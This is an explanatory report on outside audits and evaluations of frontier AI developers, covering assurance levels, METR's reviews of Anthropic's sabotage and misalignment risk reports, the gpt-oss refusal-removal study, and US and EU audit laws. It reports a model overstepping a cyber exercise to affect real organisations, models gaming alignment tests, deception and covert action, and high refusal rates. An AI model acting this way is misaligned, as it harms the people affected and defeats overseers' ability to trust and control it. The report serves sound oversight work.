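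Developers have also asked for shared standards. Anthropic thinks that third parties should ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate, because developers may differ greatly on what makes a good argument. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on a series of limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It left the exact limits open but suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, as one common measure. Two auditors who ran the same model on the same text would get the same perplexity, but they still wouldn't know how well the model could break into a network. They might use the figure to decide when to examine a model more closely, but they couldn't use it to determine whether the model had failed.

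Financial auditors measure errors in money, which is what their readers care about. Setting a materiality limit also takes judgement, but auditors can add up the errors and compare the total with that limit. An AI auditor who finds a slightly weak filter and a slightly careless release committee has no common unit for adding them up.

A common scale lets others see bad judgement, though it doesn't prevent it. When Arthur Andersen dismissed Enron's errors as immaterial, anyone with the figures could work out that the errors came to nearly half of that year's profit. Someone who suspects a frontier developer of being similarly lenient about cyberattacks has no such percentage to calculate.

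## What have outside reviews of frontier developers done so far?

Two reviewers could both call a developer's risk low, even if one spent a week reading the company's own report and the other spent a year in its offices. Accountants deal with this by offering two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the level of a full audit, they test the records and state that in their opinion the accounts are fair. For limited assurance, they mostly question managers and look for inconsistent figures, then report only that they saw nothing to suggest a material error. A lender may accept limited assurance, which costs less, for a small loan.

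### Four levels for AI

Brundage and colleagues extend this idea into four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how much the auditors have to take on trust. The researchers attach "very high uncertainty" to their cost estimates.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they take on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, its written reasoning, some internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 |
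| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, computing records, decision records, staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data, and any decision they want to examine | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
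| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

If a developer were secretly training a dangerous model, auditors at levels 1 and 2 would probably miss it. At level 3, the computing records should reveal a large training run, and at level 4 auditors should be able to detect even a fairly small one.

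Level 1 resembles an accountant's limited assurance. In the paper's example, the auditors report that in a three-week evaluation they found no evidence of a particular hacking ability. At level 2 they can make a positive statement, for instance that they reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. This is closer to reasonable assurance but falls short, because financial auditors must plan for material fraud, while level 2 auditors assume that the company is honest.

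Brundage and colleagues call level 1 the peak of current practice. As of December 2025, only a few recent reviews qualified. The paper concedes that some other fields would not call such work an audit. It recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, partly because the tools are missing. Auditors would need to account for a company's computing use closely enough to rule out hidden training runs, which is technically difficult. Level 4 also requires proof that nobody has tampered with the logs or the chips, and auditors might have to destroy samples of hardware to obtain it. Anthropic and Britain's AISI have tried a secure computing environment that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small systems outside production. Someone other than the audited company would also have to pay for level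 3 audits, and level 4 would probably need government involvement. Brundage and colleagues guessed that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

### METR and Anthropic's risk reports

The longest series of published reviews concerns Anthropic, which writes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the first report, a trial run titled *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low, though not quite negligible. METR read drafts with and without redactions, consulted other internal documents and questioned Anthropic's staff. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) broadly agreed with the conclusion.

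Brundage and colleagues count this METR review among the first level 1 audits. But METR had earlier said it did not mean to claim that it had audited anyone, and it acknowledged that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a similar argument about Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed a version from February and a revised one from March. It found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly but wanted more analysis in places.

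In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, automating research. After seeing non-public material, METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic planned changes to the report, so METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, in which it still found the support inadequate.

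That verdict was about Anthropic's argument, and a company can make a poor argument for a true conclusion. A reviewer therefore has to judge both whether the risk is low and whether the company has shown that it is.

In October 2026, METR answered these two questions differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gave three main kinds of reason to think that its models would not cause a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. The models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, they were unlikely to be severely misaligned, and the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm if they were. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was low, based mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on alignment training or safeguards.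 They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

METR gave its best guess and explained how weak the evidence for it was. A financial auditor who could not get enough evidence would qualify the opinion or give none. METR's approach tells readers more than a refusal would, but a customer who reads quickly may remember only that METR agreed with Anthropic.

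The reason METR agreed also affects how long its agreement remains useful. Good safeguards may contain a company's next model too, but if the current model is safe mostly because it is not capable enough to do great harm, the next one may not be safe. The review covered Anthropic's models as of July. By the time it came out on 20 October, METR had tested a newer one, Claude Mythos 5.1.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so in one respect they did less than level 1 auditors, who also run tests. Even so, the internal version included examples, missing from the public one, that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR reports that its conclusions did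 not change.

METR (2026) assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It based its assessment primarily on background information and on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR supplemented this with its own tests, for which it had access to the model for ten business days. METR was not paid for this work, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

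METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Seventeen recommendations for OpenAI

OpenAI commissioned a narrower review in 2025, before it released gpt-oss-120b. Anyone can download and retrain this open-weight model, so a criminal could remove its safeguards. To find out how dangerous such a person could make it, OpenAI's researchers trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, gave it extra training in biology and hacking, and tested whether it reached the High level in the company's framework. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that it did not.

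Because such experiments need a lot of resources, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the experiments. METR (2025) and other reviewers received a draft paper, a description of the training data, and test transcripts. The draft reported preliminary results from a different model, o4-mini. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the model was wise, or what someone with far more resources than the assumed attacker could do with it.

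METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight, plus one it considered partly addressed. In one of the urgent recommendations, METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on all but ProtocolQA among four biology tests, so a model's score on ProtocolQA could decide whether OpenAI rated the model High. An earlier version of the test had overstated models' performance, and OpenAI corrected the fault and reran it on every model.

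METR made less progress when it asked which results would have counted as High. OpenAI first said it decided this through a "holistic process". It later said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risk, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. So the reviewers could help OpenAI measure more accurately, but they could not compare the results with the threshold for High.

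METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It removed one passage comparing the published paper with the confidential draft, but did not change its conclusions.

### Competitors test each other

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. Each company used its own in-house tests, and both relaxed some of the safeguards around their models for the exercise. Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They wanted to know how the models behaved in difficult situations, such as when a user asked for help with a crime or when deception would help a model reach its goal.

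Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more questions but made more mistakes. Which company's models did better on that test depends on how much weight wrong answers get relative to refusals, and the two companies had no common rule for setting that weight.

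Competitors have the expertise to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them, but they may go easy on each other if each expects the other to publish its findings. In this case, neither company said whether the other's models were safe to release, and both warned against treating the results as exact comparisons.

### Government testers

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models from several developers before release. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that the developers then fixed. Some developers have given government institutes deeper access than most outsiders get, including access to internal documents and models' written reasoning. The institutes mainly answer technical questions, such as whether GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a hardened network, and do not give an overall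 opinion on a developer.

Such tests can cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. OpenAI has also reported incidents during outside evaluations of its models, including one in which a misconfigured test environment gave the models internet access.

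### What has changed since December 2025

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR the kind of access Anthropic employees have. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR has six people at the company, which cannot veto their findings. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity.

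These arrangements partly close the gaps that Brundage and colleagues found in their survey of practice. The middle column below summarises that survey.

| Dimension | December 2025 | Main change since |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Sparse and inconsistent, with some evaluators not even named | METR publishes its reviews and states whether the company redacted anything |
| Access | Mostly the same as an ordinary user's | METR has employee-like access at Anthropic |
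| Rigour | Very uneven, and few published the threats they had in mind | Anthropic's risk reports set out threats and arguments, which METR has often found weak |
| Standardisation | Confidential contracts, written case by case | More guidance, but no agreed standard |
| Continuous monitoring | One-off snapshots | Evaluators inside Anthropic can follow models during training |
| Scope | Mostly models, rarely the organisation | METR has examined the AI agents that four developers use internally |
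| Scale and independence | Voluntary, with few developers taking part and evaluators dependent on their goodwill | More evaluators and money, but still much dependence on the companies |

Access has improved most, at least at Anthropic. If METR can question staff and follow decisions for months, its work there could reach level 2. But evaluators also need to know how to use that access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report it. There is also no settled way to pay them.

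### Attempts at common rules

Several groups have tried to write practical rules for outside evaluations. One is the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR and Transluce. Its first published standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and freedom to report. A shared standard like this could help a small organisation refuse a contract that lets the company suppress bad results. AEF-1 does not specify which tests to run or which results are acceptable.

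OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design tests. One reason it gives is that many older evaluations treated models as chatbots that answer a single question. A method designed for chatbots may reveal little about an agent that works for hours with software tools.

Governments are also sharing advice on evaluation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which links nine countries and the European Union, issued a best-practice document in July that deals with third-party evaluators. AISI summarises related advice from two national institutes. The Canadian institute advises evaluators to be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or bypass a safeguard. The French institute advises evaluators with little time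 or money to start by asking which decision their results will inform.

Some specialists doubt that the field is ready for rules about auditing. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports many questions about the science and the evaluators' independence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature. Companies rarely make structured claims about loss of control that an outsider could prove or disprove, and no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may show only that the model learned in training to do well on such tests.

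Cotra's objection applies more to some subjects than to others. Auditors can already confirm that a company ran a test before release, and a common standard for that work would be useful now. A standard for judging whether a model secretly has bad intentions would be premature, because it might make everyone use the same unreliable test.

### Could another team repeat the work?

METR comes closest to having a shared procedure. Its reviews from early 2026 summarise the company's case and then assess it, and its reports usually state how much the company redacted. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR also assessed four developers over the same four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March 2026. But this is one organisation's procedure. The gpt-oss review produced a list of recommendations, the reciprocal tests compared behaviour, and AISI measures abilities, so readers can't compare the results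 as they could four audit opinions.

Repeating an individual test is fairly realistic if the second team has the same model, tools and settings, and runs the test enough times. Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in nine of AISI's 43 runs, or 21 per cent. If the runs were independent, a second team using the same method but running it only five times would have had a 31 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.79^5). It would have needed 13 runs to reduce that chance to below 5 per cent.

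The gpt-oss experiments are a special case because anyone can download the model. Outsiders with enough computing power could attempt their own version, but they would lack OpenAI's training data and software. If they made the model more dangerous than OpenAI had, they would refute OpenAI's conclusion, but a failure might only mean that they were less skilled.

METR's judgments about Anthropic are the hardest to repeat. A second team would need the internal report and, for some reviews, the same interviews and documents. It would also have to decide how much weight to give a model's limited abilities, a flawed monitoring system or a reassuring alignment test, and METR has no formula for that.

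There have been a few comparisons, but they are partial because in each case one of the two parties was the company that built the model. Two Anthropic researchers reviewed the 2025 pilot report separately from METR, and both Anthropic and AISI investigated the Mythos 5 incident. A better test would be to give the same unredacted risk report to two outside teams, keep them from conferring, and publish both conclusions. At the upper end of the level 1 estimates, a second team would cost about $600,000, which is small compared with the billion dollars Anthropic expects to invest in evaluation.

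## What do the new laws and pledges ask of auditors?

METR can review Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic lets it, and it uses its own method. Legislators could make audits compulsory and prescribe how auditors must carry them out. Illinois made audits compulsory in 2026. The American laws and pledges of that year contain far more detail about who may audit and what a report must include than about how to examine a model.

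### A yearly audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and the audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

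Each of these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
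- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

A chatbot that encourages one user to self-harm falls outside this definition.

The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of models it uses internally. An auditor in Illinois would have a reason to ask about a hidden model B. But the Act doesn't set the thresholds itself, so the company writes most of the criteria for its own audit.

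The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires the framework, a transparency report with each new model, and regular summaries of internal risk assessments for the state. The required audit does not cover the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours, because that duty is in Section 15.

Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could require the auditor to check more than paperwork. Suppose a developer announces that its model can't help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. To report on compliance, the auditor would have to consider whether that is materially false, which depends on what the model can do. The Act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, so a cautious auditor might check only whether the company had decent evidence, but would still need to know what counts as decent evidence.

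The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the company has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommended improvements
- a detailed assessment of internal controls
- the audit staff, their conflicts of interest, and how the auditor manages such conflicts
- the method, and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature

The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Auditors must describe their methods, so readers will be able to see how two audits differed. Comparing the conclusions may be harder, because the Act doesn't define "substantially" or "material". For example, a company might break two of the 40 promises in its framework. Most auditors would probably still find substantial compliance if it had published two documents a week late, but many would not if it had skipped the biological and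 cyber tests before a release.

The Act forbids the auditor and the company to have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models. The company still chooses and pays the auditor. The Act does not expressly stop an auditor from judging controls it helped to design, or from selling the company other services, a practice Congress restricted for financial auditors after Enron.

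Illinois has also not created a body to license auditors or inspect their work. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a company that skips its audit or breaks its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The Act has no penalty for an auditor who does the job badly.

### Which standards are "generally accepted"?

The Illinois Act requires auditors to work in a way "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules cover tasks such as sampling invoices and confirming debts, which are not part of auditing a safety framework. No standards body has issued an accepted equivalent for the safety of models, and the Act neither defines the phrase nor appoints anyone to write one.

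The phrase is most workable if it means the general attestation standards that accountants follow when they report on something other than accounts. Accountants already use the AICPA's version for SOC 2 reports, and ISAE 3000 is a similar international standard. The AICPA also has specific rules for reporting on compliance with laws and contracts.

These standards would require auditors to be independent, gather enough evidence, document it and state their level of assurance, which the Illinois Act leaves open. The AICPA bars accountants from giving limited assurance that a company complies with a law, so a developer that hired an accounting firm on these terms would have to undergo the more thorough kind of examination.

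But an accountant may accept such work only if the criteria are suitable, meaning relevant, objective, complete and measurable. Three promises a developer might have to keep show where these requirements are hard to meet.

1. The company will publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework. The auditor compares two dates.
2. A named executive will read the biological test results before every release. The auditor looks at records and interviews the executive.
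3. Safeguards will "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as OpenAI's framework puts it. This promise is not measurable as it stands.

For the third promise, the accountant could ask the company to define "sufficiently", but then the company would again be setting the standard it is judged against. The accountant could instead leave the promise out of the conclusion and explain why, though readers would then learn nothing about the question that probably matters most to them.

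General attestation standards could therefore support much of the compliance audit that Illinois requires, but they don't specify how hard an auditor should try to draw out a model's abilities, or what result is too dangerous. They are also written for accountants, and METR, which is not an accounting firm, could argue that its own reviews represent "best practices". In 2028, an accounting firm might inspect records while a nonprofit reruns tests, and both could plausibly claim to have followed the law.

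### Why other states left the duty out

Illinois is so far the only state with this duty. An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required a yearly independent audit, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill became law in December 2025. California legislators also removed an audit requirement from SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers, before it passed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill. Other California bills, including one on companion chatbots, lost their audit requirements too.

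The committee's analysis quotes a possible explanation from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups, which called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and complained that it lacked standard procedures and rules for auditors' conduct. These groups represent companies that might have to pay for audits, so they have an interest in delay. But the committee took the objection seriously and concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for who may audit and by what standards.

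### California regulates the auditors first

In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws that deal with auditors but don't require any developer to hire one. Under an early version of the first, SB 813, the state's Attorney General would have approved private bodies to certify models, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A developer sued over a certified model would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. By June 2026 the bill instead created a commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance and one for safety practices well above that.

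Legislators removed both the commission and its standards on 24 August. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organizations". Each applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it wants to use. The agency must consider the applicant's expertise and independence, take account of existing standards, and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

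These groups will help identify standards, but the agency doesn't have to write one that models must meet. The Transparency Coalition, which gave input on the bills, says the two laws work together to create industry standards, but the final text doesn't guarantee that. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework". A company might still want an audit for legal protection. If its AI causes harm, a court may treat an audit that followed an identified standard as relevant, though not conclusive.

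The Business Software Alliance (2026), a lobby group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed the bill even after the August amendments. It argued that methods still vary too much for a state to designate auditors, and that the bill did not require applicants to have a record of similar work, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. This criticism is largely fair, because a state designation could lend credibility to an untested method. But the group also welcomed the removal of the state's own standards, which might have supplied some of the missing criteria. It prefers international standards, along with risk management programmes and impact assessments by the companies themselves. The international standards published so far mostly cover a company's processes.

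The second law sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may then sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that only measures how well a model can hack would probably not need to register.

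To register, an auditor must pay a fee and list any certifications it has. It must also submit a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies and gives the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The law does not require an entrance exam or a minimum track record, and the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Registration is therefore a much weaker check than accreditation, but it gives people somewhere to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules.

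AB 1405 has stricter independence rules than the Illinois Act. Auditors may not judge systems they designed, and nobody may negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Someone who had material responsibility at the company for the matter under audit must wait 12 months before joining the audit team. Auditors must also disclose the audit's limits in their report, including anything within the agreed scope that they did not assess and any material gaps in access.

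California requires registered auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Unlike the Illinois wording, this allows for the possibility that there are none. Licensed accountants satisfy the rules on reports and independence if they follow the AICPA's attestation standards and code of conduct, and their report covers the required subjects. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. The law leaves the method largely unspecified for other auditors.

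Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend a bill. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider that bill in early 2027.

### Europe requires outside tests, with two exceptions

The EU's AI Act, in wording much like Illinois's, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", although few such protocols exist for dangerous abilities. The EU's code of practice provides more detail.

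Developers who sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. The developer makes this comparison itself, and the new model must, among other conditions, score no higher on relevant benchmarks. A new flagship model will usually score higher, so the exception should mainly help smaller models and minor updates.

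The second exception applies if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is sensible while experts are scarce, but a developer might also get no applicants because it offers unattractive terms.

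The code goes further on method than the American laws. It calls for valid and reproducible tests, serious efforts to draw out a model's abilities, and suitable access to the model, which may include versions with few safeguards. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1. It does not prescribe particular tests, and the developer decides whether the results are acceptable. External evaluators supply evidence about the model but do not audit the company's compliance with the code.

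Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It may evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

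This removes one common source of bias, because the developer neither picks nor pays the evaluator. The fines are also much larger than in Illinois, at up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. But the Commission may open an evaluation when it sees a reason to, and need not examine every developer each year. The Act also leaves the detailed arrangements to further rules, so it does not give the Commission's experts a test or pass mark.

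### An auditor by New Year's Eve

The White House accord is the shortest of these texts and has the earliest deadline. President Trump and executives of six companies signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it provides for four layers of control. Each company sets up internal controls over its models' abilities and alignment, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" then assesses the controls. An independent board committee receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

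Listed companies arrange their financial controls similarly, with internal auditors, external auditors and an audit committee, but their external auditors also have accounting standards, auditing standards and a regulator. The accord creates no legal duties, though it leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. The companies in the accord did agree to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

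In December the companies agreed on deadlines with a White House task force. Stan reports that by 31 December 2026 each company must form its internal safety team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. It must adopt minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Each company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards that the auditor will presumably apply. This could help if the auditor points out weak standards before the company adopts them, but an auditor that helps write the standards may later have to judge its own work.

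Desai criticises the accord for not defining who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells such assessments, but the accord does leave these points undefined. Two companies could therefore meet the December deadline with assessments of very different rigour. One could hire an accounting firm to confirm that its controls exist, while the other could invite researchers to try to defeat them.

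### A licensing plan in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal bill that could go further. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license auditors, set their qualifications and standards of practice, and discipline those who broke the rules. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor twice a year. The auditor would check compliance with the law and assess whether the company's framework and safeguards were adequate, which Illinois does not explicitly require.

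Anthropic also proposed mandatory outside evaluation that month. Under its plan, evaluators would see a developer's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and publish any disagreement with the report's main claims. The government would develop standards for evaluators and consider licensing them. The proposed evaluations resemble the reviews METR already does for Anthropic, so Anthropic would have less to change than some of its competitors.

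Congress has not required frontier developers to undergo audits. If it does, companies might not need separate audits for Illinois, which will accept compliance with a federal law that the state has designated as at least as strict as its own. The federal draft would give AI auditors the closest equivalent to the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of public companies.

| Law or pledge | Who audits or tests | Against what | By which method | Who supervises the auditor |
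|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | A third party hired by the developer | Section 10 of the Act and the developer's own framework | "Generally accepted" standards, which the Act does not define | No dedicated body |
| California AB 1405, from 2029 | A registered auditor, if a company hires one | State law | Recognised standards where they exist; AICPA standards for accountants | A state agency, or the accountancy board for accountants |
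| California SB 813, criteria due by 2028 | A designated organisation, if a company hires one | Not fixed | Methods the organisation proposes | The same state agency |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody yet | Not fixed | Not fixed | A commission is studying licensing |
| EU code of practice | Independent evaluators found by the developer, with two exceptions | Systemic risks, with limits the developer sets | Rigorous model tests, but no fixed set | No dedicated body; the Commission supervises the developer |
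| EU AI Act, Commission powers since August 2026 | The Commission or experts it appoints | The Act's duties and systemic risks | Not fixed in the Act | The Commission |
| White House accord, hiring deadline 31 December 2026 | An auditor or evaluator hired by the company | The company's own controls | Not defined | No outside body; a board committee receives the reports |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | A licensed auditor, twice a year | The Act, and whether the framework is adequate | Standards of practice from a federal centre | The same federal centre |

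## Could AI audits become formal exercises?

From 2028, Illinois will have auditors judge frontier AI developers mostly against frameworks the developers wrote themselves. The auditors are supposed to follow "generally accepted" standards, but nobody has yet written such standards for AI safety. These audits could become a formality even if everyone involved is honest.

### Four reasonable steps

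Suppose a developer's framework promises "appropriate" biological testing before each release. The auditor asks what "appropriate" means, and the company says it means running its usual set of 500 questions. The auditor has no outside standard for judging this answer and accepts it, so the company has chosen the scope of its own audit.

The company also pays the auditor and can hire a different one next year. If the auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from this client and hopes to keep it for ten years, a harsh report puts $2 million at risk. A lenient report would hurt the auditor's reputation only if people learned that it was wrong, and few outsiders can check because the evidence is confidential.

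The auditor can establish in a morning that the company ran the 500 questions and that an executive signed the results. Finding out whether those questions would reveal a dangerous model could take months, and experts might still disagree about the answer. An auditor that may have to defend every conclusion will prefer to spend its time on those it can prove with documents.

Finally, the auditor correctly reports that the company followed its testing procedure. The company announces, also correctly, that independent auditors have reviewed its biological safeguards, and a customer mistakenly takes this to mean that the model is safe.

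Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu called this kind of result "audit washing" in a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank. They modelled the term on greenwashing and argued that a poorly defined audit can give false assurance and even excuse the harm it was meant to reduce. To prevent this, they proposed settling who audits, what they examine, why, and by which standards.

Their warning can be checked against experience, because governments have several times required audits of technology companies before anyone had agreed on a method.

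### Three rounds of platform audits in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo a yearly audit at their own expense. An auditor must not have sold the company other services in the previous 12 months, charge a fee that depends on the result, or serve the same company for more than ten years in a row. These independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois.

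Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the Big Four accounting firms, carried out 17 of them (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*). The European Commission's rules for conducting the audits had left most benchmarks open. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) quotes an early warning that companies could supply the "answer key" for grading their own homework.

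Much of this came true. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's contract with Meta barred EY from interpreting the law, and that EY's assurance report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. EY copied its audit criteria from the text of the law and added Meta's definitions where they existed. For example, the law requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a "timely" manner, which Meta defined as 72 hours. Holznagel could not find any place in the Facebook audit where EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

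Auditors also tested the same duty in different ways. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of four social media services. The table shows two of the duties it examined: letting users change how the service recommends content, and not targeting advertisements at users known "with reasonable certainty" to be minors.

| Service and auditor | Control over recommendations | Identifying minors |
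|---|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Reported that the system sorted adults from minors with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures |
| Facebook and Instagram (EY) | Confirmed that users could find and change the setting | Accepted the age that users state |
| TikTok (KPMG) | Could not get enough evidence that the settings had worked throughout the year | Left TikTok's ability to determine ages unexamined, because of a Commission investigation |

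KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted the limits of its evidence, while the other services' auditors gave positive ones despite similar difficulties. If this pattern continued, it would reward auditors for saying less about what they could not establish. Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the reports, so the auditors may have done more than they described.

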